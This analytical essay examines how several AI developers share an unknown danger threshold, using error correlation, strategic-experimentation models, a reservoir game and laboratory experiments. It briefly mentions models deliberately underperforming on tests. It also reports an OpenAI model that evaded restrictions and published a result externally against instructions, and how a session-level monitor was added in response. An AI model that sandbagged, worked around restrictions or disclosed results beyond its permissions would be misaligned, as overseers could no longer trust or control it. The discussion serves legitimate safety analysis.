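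Perfectly shared errors make a crossing less likely than independent errors do, but when one happens, all five developers cross together and none has a dissenting estimate. With independent errors, about 95% of crossings involve just one developer. The other four have stopped at levels that are still safe, and their visible restraint is evidence that the fifth went too far.

Most real errors will lie between these extremes. Each developer's error has a part that all of them share and a part that is its own. The shared part raises or lowers all five estimates together, so only the separate parts determine who is the most optimistic. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the joint risk with margins of 2σ is 8.4%. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 5.9%, still more than twice the risk each developer has calculated. Each developer's figure is close to the joint risk only when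 the correlation is very close to 1.

*A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* sets out Slepian's lemma, which implies that the largest of several normal errors tends to be larger when the errors are less correlated. Independence is therefore the worst case, unless developers tend to err in opposite directions. Even then, the joint risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, which for five developers is 11.4%. By the same bound, margins of 2.6σ keep the joint risk at about 2.3% or below whatever the correlation, so developers can correct their margins without measuring it.

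Developers do have to know σ, and shared errors make it easy to underestimate. Suppose they use the spread between their estimates to judge how wrong they could be. The spread reflects only the errors they don't share, so close agreement is weak evidence that they are right. At a correlation of 0.8, the spread implies a standard deviation of 0.45σ, or 1.8 units when the true figure is 4. A developer that keeps twice this amount has a margin of 3.6 units and believes its chance of crossing is 2.3%. Its true chance is about 19%, and the chance that at least one of five developers crosses is about 35%.

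### Which mistakes developers are likely to share

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, in the hope that their faults will not coincide. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared the failures of separately written programs. The programs failed at the same time significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of fault caused most of these simultaneous failures. Programmers with the same training and reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. But later work by Les Hatton found that several versions could still be more reliable than one, so the programmers' mistakes did not overlap completely.

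AI developers have a good deal in common too. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge created by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, according to Anterola and colleagues. If that test misses a dangerous skill, both companies will miss it. Models that recognise a test and perform below their ability would be another shared source of error, and would push every developer towards underestimating its systems' abilities.

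Under most AI safety frameworks, developers judge a new model by what it adds to existing AI systems, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The paper warns that intolerable risks could gradually come to seem normal. Each developer compares its model with a baseline that the others have helped to raise, so they can all judge each increase to be small and overlook the total.

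If developers rely on AI models to help judge danger, they may adopt the models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models share the most mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate how much faulty judgement the models share, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, whatever their methods.

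Staff carry methods and assumptions from one company to another. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports, using figures from the data company Zeki, that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the preceding 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures don't single out the people who estimate danger, so they show only that methods and assumptions could spread this way. DeepMind has meanwhile made it harder for them to spread through publication, by reviewing more strictly what its researchers may publish and embargoing some papers for six months.

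Other errors are likely to affect only one developer. Only Anthropic runs the biological trials described above, and OpenAI has its own test of laboratory troubleshooting. Developers also differ in how well they can draw out their models' capabilities, and a team that does this badly will underestimate its own model without affecting anyone else's estimate.

Their written thresholds differ as well. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so the same model could cross the first but not the second. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that the differences are large enough to make it hard for outsiders to compare the companies. The normal model doesn't cover the part of this disagreement that is about what counts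 as danger rather than where it begins. But with so much testing and defining done privately, a correlation near 1 is hard to believe. The joint risk is then well above the individual figure, and there is also a substantial shared error that comparing the companies would not reveal.

### When each developer has its own breaking point

So far, one threshold has applied to every developer, but some dangers depend on a developer's own safeguards, such as its server security or misuse filters. Thieves could steal a dangerous model at level 50 from a company with poor security, while a better-defended rival keeps one at level 60 safe. Each developer then has its own threshold, and the one that fails could be far behind the frontier.

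As with separate thresholds, if five developers each have an independent 2% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. For ten developers, it is 18.3%. The group's risk is higher even if every developer knows its own odds exactly, because the group has more chances to fail. To keep the total for five at 2%, each would have to cut its own risk to 0.4%.

When developers have separate breaking points, any developer that stops or improves its safeguards reduces the total risk, even if it is far behind the leader. Its stopping might not make anyone safer if a single threshold applied to all developers.

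*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, applies the same formula to several AI subsystems within one company and calls it naive, partly because developers respond to warning signs. If a system tries to copy itself out of the company's control and fails, its developer will probably watch similar systems more closely. Developers could lower the 9.6% in the same way by telling one another about such near misses. Reacting only after the first actual failure can prevent a second, but it can't change the chance that at least one occurs.

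Separate breaking points can also be correlated. If all five developers bought the same security software, one flaw could expose them all. The chance of at least one failure would fall back towards 2%, but failures would tend to happen together, and five models might be stolen at once.

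## What does one developer's uneventful step tell the others?

When one developer passes a level without visible harm, the others learn something about where the threshold is. In the turn-taking example, all but the first developer relied on this when they started from the frontier. How much a follower can safely conclude depends on what it already believed about the threshold and on how far the leader's experience applies to the follower's systems.

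### Old ground and new ground

Suppose for now that harm appears immediately and that every developer has equally good safeguards. A leader takes four steps of 2, from level 0 to level 8, and nothing goes wrong. The threshold must lie beyond 8, so a follower can build a system at level 8 without any risk. Going from 8 to 10 could still cause harm, because nobody has built a system beyond level 8. Whether the leader's success makes that step look safer depends on how the hazard rate changes.

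Under the earlier uniform belief, in which the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the first 100 units, a step of 2 now carries a risk of 2/92 instead of 2/100. With a constant hazard rate, the risk doesn't change.

With a falling hazard rate, the next step does become safer. Suppose the chance of reaching level s without crossing the threshold is 50/(50 + s). The chance that a step of 2 from level s crosses it is then

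1 − (50 + s)/(52 + s) = 2/(52 + s),

which is 3.8% at level 0, 3.3% at level 8 and 2.0% at level 50. The table compares the three beliefs. Its last two columns give the median distance to the threshold, meaning that the threshold is as likely to be nearer than this as further away.

| Belief about the threshold | Risk of a step of 2 from level 0 | From level 8 | From level 50 | Median distance ahead at level 0 | At level 50 |
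|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere up to 100 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 50 | 25 |
| Constant hazard rate of 1% per unit | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69 | 69 |
| Falling hazard rate | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 50 | 100 |

The falling rate fits a developer that thinks every unit is equally dangerous but doesn't know how dangerous. Suppose its guesses about the danger per unit average 2% and follow an exponential distribution, with low rates more likely than high ones. Each safe unit is evidence against the high rates, and after 50 safe units the average has fallen to 1%. A developer that started with the uniform belief would have learned only that the threshold isn't in those 50 units, but this one has also learned that units are generally less dangerous than it feared.

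A safe record may not show which belief is right. The uniform belief and the falling rate both implied a 50% chance of reaching level 50 unharmed, so reaching it favours neither. But the uniform belief implies a 4% risk for the next step, while the falling rate implies 2%. Two developers that both accept a 2% risk per step could therefore respond to the same record in opposite ways. By level 50, the one that holds the uniform belief must halve its steps, while the one that believes in the falling rate can double them.

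A run of safe steps is therefore a good reason for a follower to catch up, but not necessarily a reason for anyone to go further. Justifying further steps takes a separate argument that most of the danger lay in the early ones. With AI, most of the danger may lie in later steps, if OpenAI's Pachocki is right that alignment checks will become less reliable.

### Harm that has not appeared yet

The follower's free passage to level 8 disappears if harm is slow to show. Let p be the chance that a step crossed the threshold, and u the share of crossings that would still be hidden by now. If nothing has gone wrong, the chance that the step crossed is

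pu / (1 − p + pu).

If p is 2% and half of crossings would still be hidden, the chance of a hidden crossing is 0.01/0.99, or about 1%, the same as the lone developer faced earlier after its first uneventful wait. If nine-tenths of crossings would still be hidden, the chance is 1.8%, so the other developers have learned very little by watching.

Turn-taking makes this worse because it leaves less time between steps. Suppose half of all threshold crossings cause visible harm within six months, and half of the remainder do so in each six months after that. A lone developer takes a step of 2 every six months. If it has seen no harm six months after its fourth step, there is a 2.0% chance that it is already past the threshold. If five developers take turns instead, spaced evenly over six months, the first four take those same four steps, and the fifth is ready to move less than five months after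 the first one stepped. If no harm has appeared by then, there is a 5.9% chance that the group has already crossed. The fifth developer's own step raises the chance that it is past the threshold to 7.9%, but it will have calculated 2.2% if it treated the other four steps as safe.

Both cases involve four steps and no warnings, but the lone developer's record covers two years of observation. A follower should therefore consider how many months a system has been in use, and give a rapid series of uneventful steps much less weight than a slow one.

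Outsiders also see less than the leader. If half of crossings have produced a problem that the leader notices, and it tells others about only half of those, three-quarters of crossings remain hidden from its rivals. When the leader has noticed nothing, it can put the risk at 1.0%, but its rivals should put it at 1.5%. Rivals can infer more from a leader's silence if that leader reports problems promptly.

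### Someone else's safeguards

The danger threshold depends on safeguards, so a leader's uneventful step is evidence only about systems with the leader's training, monitoring and security. A follower may build an equally capable system without matching any of these.

Suppose the leader has reached level 50 safely, and its breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. A follower has weaker monitoring, which puts its breaking point 6 units lower, somewhere between 44 and 94. If the follower builds a system at level 50, it believes that level has been shown to be safe, but it has a 12% chance of crossing its own breaking point. At level 52 the chance is 16%, whereas a calculation based on the leader's breaking point would give 4%. If the follower's safeguards were better than the leader's, the same calculation would overstate its risk, but the follower has to know whether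 its safeguards are better or worse.

One case shows how much a good record can depend on safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to the model, and they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

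OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, made it easier for users to see what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can interrupt it. A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a series of individually acceptable actions that leads to an unacceptable result. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had observed no serious circumvention.

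The tests OpenAI had before staff began using the model gave no sign of these failures. Another developer relying on similar tests would have been falsely reassured, and waiting longer would not have helped unless someone used the model for long tasks. The uneventful weeks after access resumed are better evidence, but only about a model running under the new monitor. A company that trains a similar model and leaves out the monitor can't count those weeks as evidence that its own model is safe.

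One of the failures also made a new training method public before OpenAI published the safety lesson. The model had found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest, and it posted the result on a public website although it had been told to report only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, which cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the model's submission. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the contest. Rivals could use the new method immediately without knowing anything about the safeguards that had failed to contain it, although training a small model in a contest is far from building a frontier system.

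### Letting someone else go first

Developers can also learn from one another in ways that make them safer. OpenAI said it published its account partly to help others prepare, and a company with a similar model can now test for the same failures before its staff start using the model. A developer that expects such lessons has a reason to let someone else go first, and if enough developers waited, frontier development would slow down.

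Economists study this choice as strategic experimentation. In the usual model, each player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so each player can learn from the others' results. These are called bandit models, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed two opposing effects in 1999. Players are tempted to free-ride by leaving others to try the risky option. But they also have a reason to try it themselves, because encouraging results may persuade others to join in, and the first player then learns from their trials too.

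Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a version in which a good risky option produces occasional successes and a bad one never does. One of their examples is a new drug that several health authorities could try. The first cure shows everyone that the drug works, and as long as there is none, all the authorities become gradually more pessimistic. If N players cooperate, they should give up when their belief that the option is good falls to

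μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs),

where s is the average payoff of the safe option, g is that of a good risky option, and μ measures impatience relative to how quickly successes arrive. Take a good option that pays twice as much as the safe one, and set μ to 1. A lone player stops when its belief falls to 1/3. Five players who cooperate continue until it falls to 1/7, because each success benefits all five. In the equilibrium where all five follow the same strategy, each looking after its own interests, Keller and colleagues found that they stop at 1/3, just as one player would. The second of Bolton and Harris's effects is absent here, because a player that has a success already knows the option is good and gains nothing from other people's later trials.

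More sharing can strengthen free-riding. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) varies the chance that players see one another's results in a two-period model. The more they expect to see, the less willing they are to experiment in the first period, though the effect can be modest. Suppose a favourable new option gains 1 with probability one half and loses 0.5 otherwise, an unfavourable one always loses 0.5, and players give both periods equal weight. By the paper's formula for two players, both will try the option if they think the chance that it is favourable is above 57% when they can't see each other's results, or above 62% when they are certain to see them.

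If AI developers behaved like this, publishing results would make them more cautious. The economists treat free-riding as a loss because players who hold back find fewer useful things, but the same reluctance could protect everyone if a single trial could harm them all.

### When no news is good news

Every quiet month is discouraging in the drug example, but it encourages developers watching for harm to continue. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyses this second kind of learning, using the example of lithium-ion batteries in passenger aircraft, which are lighter than the older nickel–cadmium type. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

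Suppose an airline thinks there is a 50% chance that a new type of battery is faulty, and that if it is, it will break down within a year in 20% of aircraft. Suppose also that a sound battery never fails. If one airline flies one aircraft for a year without trouble, the chance that the battery is sound rises from 50% to 56%. If five airlines each do this, it rises to 75%. This inference is reasonable as long as the five aircraft fail independently.

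Keller and Rady proved that the presence of other players always encourages experimentation in this setting. A group will try the risky machine at beliefs so pessimistic that a lone player would refuse, because if an early trial goes well, others will join in and produce more information for the player that went first. Free-riding still keeps experimentation below what the players would choose if they cooperated. But the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that developers will wait for one another, because developers would learn about the danger threshold through bad news, and in that setting a group goes further than one player would.

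Companies can also see one another's products more easily than one another's internal results. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, analysed a game in which two players take turns, each seeing the other's choices but not their outcomes. They went back to the model in which the news is a success. Suppose there is an even chance that an option is good, and that a good option succeeds in half of all trials. Each player has tried it once and failed. If they could see both failures, they would put the chance that the option is good at 20%. A player that knows only about its own failure puts it at 33%. If that player sees the other keep going, it puts the chance higher still, because the other may have succeeded.

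Renault and colleagues found that players experiment more when outcomes are private than when they are public. A player may continue after a failure so that its rival will think it has succeeded and keep experimenting too. When neither player randomises and no success has occurred, the players together experiment between one and two times as much as would be best for both. When outcomes are public, they experiment less than would be best for both.

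A developer that sees a rival press on might similarly conclude that the rival has found the next level to be safe, when the rival is pressing on because it has drawn the same conclusion about the developer. In this model, the players eventually stop encouraging each other because each one's own failures pile up and make it pessimistic. Developers approaching an unseen threshold have no such failures, and each uneventful step encourages them. Private results could therefore be a greater problem for them than for the players in the game, although the theorem doesn't cover that case.

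### A trial that cannot be taken back

In all of these models, a player that gets a bad result can return to the safe option, and so can everyone who was watching. A failed trial costs the player that ran it some money and gives the others useful information. Keller and colleagues note that one player's choices affect another's payoff only through the information those choices reveal.

A company that lets a rival try a new battery or drug first avoids the losses if the product fails. But if an AI developer crosses the danger threshold, the resulting catastrophe could harm everyone, including developers that waited. If the harm is severe enough, nobody will be able to use what the failure revealed. Until a developer crosses the threshold, all of them will have seen only safe steps, however close they have come to it.

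The models also assume that players are learning about one unchanging option, as five airlines would be if they all used the same battery. But five developers moving from level 50 to level 60 are trying a new system at each step, and safe use at 58 is weak evidence about 60 unless the two systems would fail in the same ways. The model of breakdowns fits better when several companies run comparable systems at one level. Months of use without incident by all of them can be strong evidence about that level, provided that their safeguards are also comparable.

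The literature is therefore most useful for problems that a company can notice and reverse, such as the failures behind OpenAI's pause. Those failures appeared during limited use, the company could withdraw access, and the public account gives other developers a reason to change their own tests. For irreversible harm, the models still explain why developers might wait to learn from each other, but they can't establish that waiting would be enough. They also leave out commercial competition, in which a company that waits may lose its lead.

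### Evidence that would help competitors

It can be hard for developers to share safety lessons without also revealing capability lessons, as METR's investigation of Anthropic shows. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

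METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and whether anything was likely to keep the research from speeding up further. According to METR's list, quoted by thezvi, its researchers saw data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and uses its computing power, scores for unreleased models, and records crediting particular staff with particular advances. An investigator needs this kind of information to judge how quickly the danger is growing, but a competitor could use it to decide which methods to copy and which problems to work on first. The analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic also redacted, would have helped both.

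Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR said the public now has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

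McCandlish's worry has some merit. In the turn-taking model, the frontier moves more than twice as fast when followers close nine-tenths of the gap to the leader as when they close half of it, so publishing a roadmap could do damage. But an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions prevent such damage and how many protect Anthropic's business. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with such dealings, who said that information companies regard as intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic has since agreed that METR may publicly question redactions if it doesn't reveal what they cover. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, has less access and needs the company's approval to publish.

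Withholding evidence can also reduce safety, because other developers may take too much comfort from what is published. ETV Bharat reported that METR compared the public version of the August report with a private one and other internal data, and found that the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold is meant to come well before serious danger, so crossing it would not mean that Anthropic had passed the danger threshold. But a rival could have seen an uneventful summer at Anthropic while reviewers with fuller information saw a possible early warning.

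A company has some choice in how much it withholds. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about AI's effect on its own research, according to Mother Jones. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. A company may find it easier to publish figures that show little change, so OpenAI's disclosure doesn't prove that Anthropic could have released as much without helping its rivals.

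Accounts of failures seem easier to share than measurements of research speed. In its July report, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong and how it had responded without revealing how it had trained the model. But even that report's safety lessons overlapped with lessons about capability. Teaching a model to remember its instructions over a long run kept it within its limits for longer, and the same skill makes a model better at long tasks.

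## Do developers who know they share the danger hold back enough?

In the turn-taking example, each developer worked out the danger of one step without considering what the others would do next. A company that knows it shares a threshold could expect the others to step too, and shorten its own step to leave room for theirs. If every company did this, the group might stay safe without any agreement.

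### Several users of one reservoir

In Diekert's game about this kind of foresight, N users share a freshwater reservoir. It refills every period until their total use crosses an unknown threshold, after which nobody gets anything. All the users hold the same beliefs about where the threshold is.

The state of the game is a single number, s, the highest total use that has proved safe. In each period, every user draws an equal share of it, s/N, and chooses how much extra to take. User i's extra amount is dᵢ, and all the extra amounts add up to a joint step d. The chance that the reservoir survives the joint step is

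P(d) = (1 − F(s + d)) / (1 − F(s)),

which is one minus the chance of crossing for a lone developer.

A user gets a benefit u(c) from consuming c units of water. It values a benefit one period away at β times the same benefit today, where β, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. If everyone takes one step and then stays put, user i can expect

u(s/N + dᵢ) + β/(1 − β) × P(d) × u((s + d)/N).

The first term is the benefit from today's water. The rest is the value of an equal share of the new safe amount in every later period, multiplied by the chance that there is still a reservoir to draw from. The best dᵢ is the point at which taking slightly more would neither help nor hurt the user:

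u′(s/N + dᵢ) + β/(1 − β) × [P′(d) × u((s + d)/N) + (1/N) × P(d) × u′((s + d)/N)] = 0.

A prime marks a rate of change, and each of the three terms is an influence on how much water the user takes. The term outside the square brackets is private gain, because the user keeps all the extra water it takes today. The term with P′(d) is negative and represents the added risk of ruin, which would hurt everyone, although the user counts only the loss of its own share. The last term is the value of knowledge. If nothing goes wrong, everybody learns that a higher level is safe and can draw more from then on, but the user counts only its own share of that benefit.

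Ignoring the risk to others leads users to take a joint step that is too long for the group's good, while ignoring the benefit of knowledge to others has the opposite effect. Diekert can't rule out cases in which users explore too little, but in most cases they go too far.

### One step or none

Diekert proves that there is an equilibrium in which the users either take one joint step and then stop for good, or never move. An equilibrium is a set of plans that no user can improve on by changing its own plan alone. If staying put is best today, it will also be best tomorrow, because nobody will have learned anything in the meantime. If moving is best, the users may as well go the whole way at once, since splitting the distance into smaller steps wouldn't reduce the total risk.

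The step gets shorter as the safe level rises. Users who already have plenty of safe water gain less from a little more and lose more if the reservoir fails. Above a certain level, no user wants to go further as long as the others also hold still, and the danger itself keeps them there. (The proof assumes that the hazard rate never falls. Developers who grow more confident with each safe step might not stop.)

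Diekert calls this the cautious equilibrium. There is always also an aggressive equilibrium, in which every user empties the reservoir immediately. If the others are about to take everything they can, a user that holds back can't count on saving the reservoir and gets less water before it fails. Every user would prefer the cautious outcome, but each has to trust the others to hold back too.

Diekert works out how much trust that takes in a case with ten very impatient users, a reservoir of size 1, and a benefit equal to the square root of consumption. Across a wide range of safe levels, a user prefers caution even if it sees a 50% chance that all the others will empty the reservoir. But if the safe level is below 0.2, there is no separate cautious equilibrium. The ten users then have so little to lose that they take everything, whereas a lone owner starting from nothing would stop at about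 0.42.

### Five users compared with one owner

Diekert's conditions are easy to solve if benefit equals consumption. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the whole reservoir holds 1 unit, the discount factor is 0.99 and the safe level is 0.5. The results below are derived here from these conditions and don't appear in the paper.

With a discount factor of 0.99, β/(1 − β) is 99. The expected future value of the reservoir to all its users together is then

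99 × (0.5 − d)/0.5 × (0.5 + d) = 198 × (0.25 − d²).

This is highest when d is 0, so only today's extra water gives anyone a reason to move. At a joint step of d, each extra unit of water reduces the group's future value by 396d. A lone owner stops when that loss equals the one unit gained, at d = 1/396. One of N users gets the same gain but bears only 1/N of the loss, so the joint step is N/396. Dividing this by the remaining 0.5, where the threshold must lie, gives a collapse probability of N/198.

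| Users | Joint step | Chance of collapse | Chance of collapse if the discount factor is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 5.1% | 56% |

Each of the five users takes an extra 1/396, exactly what a lone owner would take. That amount alone carries a 0.5% risk. The five know that the others are doing the same and that the joint risk is 2.5%, and they go ahead anyway. Expecting the others to take extra makes a user more careful, but bearing only a fifth of the loss makes the user less careful, and at this safe level the two effects cancel out. All five would have been better off if nobody had taken extra, though only by about 0.04% of the reservoir's value.

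The number of users matters less when there is more to gain. From a safe level of 0.4, a lone owner would run a 17% chance of collapse, and five users would run a 19% chance. The four additional users add the same two percentage points as before, but a lone owner would already take most of the risk.

The last column of the table shows that patience matters a great deal, but competition can reduce it. A company that estimates a 9% chance each year of being driven out of the market should treat a discount factor of 0.99 as roughly 0.9, because it may not survive to benefit from holding back now.

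If the five patient users knew where the threshold was, they could hold total use exactly there and run no risk. Under the same assumptions, doing so is an equilibrium for any threshold above about 0.05. The economist Scott Barrett found this contrast between known and uncertain thresholds in a 2013 one-period model of climate treaties. When countries know the threshold and avoiding it is worth the cost, he wrote, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", but they usually fail to agree when its location is uncertain. In a similar one-period model by Aflaki, which Diekert also discusses, greater uncertainty leads users to consume more, though not knowing the probabilities at all may have the opposite effect. The contrast is weaker in Diekert's repeated game, because users with enough to lose stop even when they don't know where the threshold is.

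### From a reservoir to a frontier

In the reservoir example, everyone's use adds up, but the danger from AI may depend only on the most advanced system. Suppose five developers start at the same level and only the longest step matters. Each keeps the whole gain from its own step and holds a fifth of the future value that a crossing would destroy. The developer with the longest step then faces the same calculation as a user of the reservoir and stops at 5/396, so the risk is still at least 2.5%. The risk arises even when the steps don't add up, because each developer keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the loss.

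The other four developers have no reason to stay behind the frontier, because doing so doesn't reduce the danger as leaving water in the reservoir does, so they will match the leader. If they all expect a step of 0.1, which carries a 20% risk, each does best to take one too. The same is true of any common step of 5/396 or more. Diekert's users have two possible outcomes, while these developers have a whole range, and they could end up taking steps far larger than the smallest of these without anyone making a mistake.

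Diekert also assumes that users are identical, which developers aren't. In the worked example, a user who bears a share w of the total loss accepts a joint risk of up to 1/(198w). With five equal users, w is 20% and the risk is 2.5%. If one of the five bears only 5% of the loss, it will keep going until the risk is 10%. The other four users of a reservoir would then hold back completely, because total use is already higher than they want. At an AI frontier, the other developers would instead follow the one that went further. Much of the harm from crossing the danger threshold would fall on people outside the companies, so even a large developer may bear only a small share of it. A developer that bore 1% of the loss and ignored the rest would accept a risk of about 50%.

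Late warnings don't help either. Diekert considers a collapse that takes time to appear and argues that users still move once or not at all. They can't stop a collapse that past steps may already have set in motion, so they treat it like any other chance of losing the reservoir. That chance makes the future worth less to them, so they have less to lose by taking a further step. If the five users in the example faced a lasting 1% chance per period of a collapse already on its way, they would accept a new risk of 5.1% instead of 2.5%. However, Liski and Salanié found that pausing and resuming can be the best response to delay, so Diekert's claim that users move at most once is less certain here.

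### When several small steps are better than one

AI developers take many steps, and Diekert acknowledges that the use of few real resources expands once and then stops. Several changes to the main model would make small steps worthwhile, or at least unavoidable.

A developer may still take several steps because it can't take a longer one. Its computing power limits how large a model it can train. When Diekert limits the size of each step, users take the longest step they can in every period until they are near their stopping point. In the worked example, a lone owner at 0.4 that could move only 0.02 at a time would take five full steps and a tiny last one, and stop at 0.5025 instead of 0.5030. So a developer that takes steady, modest steps may just be moving as fast as it can.

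If the limit keeps rising, the temptation to take everything rises too. Diekert warns that a user who expects this, and doubts that the others will keep to the cautious plan, has a strong incentive to act before they do. Growing supplies of computing power could put AI developers in that position.

Small steps also make sense if a bigger overshoot does more damage. Diekert cites a model by Rob in which companies build production capacity without knowing how much customers will buy. Building far too much costs them much more than building too little several times, so they add capacity gradually. In one variant of Diekert's own model, users can still consume whatever water is left after a collapse. A lone owner may move in stages in this variant, but two users with the same preferences go to their stopping point in a single joint step unless they are almost perfectly patient, with a discount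 factor of about 0.998 or more. Neither user counts the extra damage its overshoot does to the other, so sharing the danger makes them move too fast as well as too far.

Diekert's main model leaves out what are probably the best reasons for AI developers to take small steps. A step could reveal a fault that gives some idea of how far away the threshold is, and a pause could give people time to move the threshold outward by improving safeguards. Both benefits depend on developers using the time between steps to look for problems and fix them.

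### Groups facing a threshold in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people hold back in games like these. In the experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in 40 groups of ten. The instructions didn't mention climate change. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Buying chips represents restraint, and buying too few as a group represents crossing the threshold.

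Ten groups knew they needed 150 chips, and eight of them succeeded. Another ten knew the number but not the size of the loss, which would be between €10 and €20, and they all succeeded. The remaining 20 groups knew only that the required number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that they were certain to fail. The other four had at best a 20% chance of succeeding, and they failed too.

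The incentives explain most of the difference. If the group knows it needs 150 chips and the other nine members buy 135, the tenth saves €5.25 by buying none instead of 15, but loses €15 because the group falls short. When the requirement is uncertain, an extra expensive chip reduces the risk by at most one percentage point, which is worth up to 15 cents to the buyer. The buyer also gets 5 cents back, so a chip that costs €1 is worth at most 20 cents to them, though it can be worth up to €2 to the whole group. Diekert's users face the same mismatch between a private cost or gain and a shared risk.

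Self-interest alone would have led these groups to buy nothing, but those uncertain only about the threshold bought 77 chips on average. About a third of their members bought exactly ten, the number available at the cheap price. People were fairly willing to show restraint when it cost them little, but groups whose members bought only the cheap chips were sure to cross the threshold.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates how precisely a group needs to know the threshold, then tests the result in an experiment. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, an extra chip within that range reduces its buyer's expected loss by €15/w. The chip's net cost is 95 cents, after the 5 cents it pays back, so buying it is worthwhile only if w is at most 15/0.95, or 15.8. Full restraint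 by everyone is an equilibrium when the range is narrower than that, but when it is wider, each member does better by leaving the expensive chips to others. The experiment had 500 participants, with ten groups of ten for each range.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
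| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The largest change comes between ranges 10 and 20 chips wide, where the theory predicted it. But the first and last rows match the 2012 study's results so closely that they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a separate replication.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a later test with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds and saw one another's contributions after each. Every player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common account. If the account ended below the threshold, the players lost 90% of what they had left. With a known threshold of $120, the groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. When the threshold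 could be anywhere from $0 to $240, their average chance was 42%.

Most of that drop would have happened even if the players had cooperated fully. When the threshold could be as high as $240, complete safety would have cost them everything they had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a fully cooperative group of risk-neutral players would contribute about $107 and have a 44% chance of avoiding the loss. The groups contributed $101 on average, far more than the $11 predicted for purely self-interested players. They came much closer to what was best for the group than the Magdeburg groups, who chose only once.

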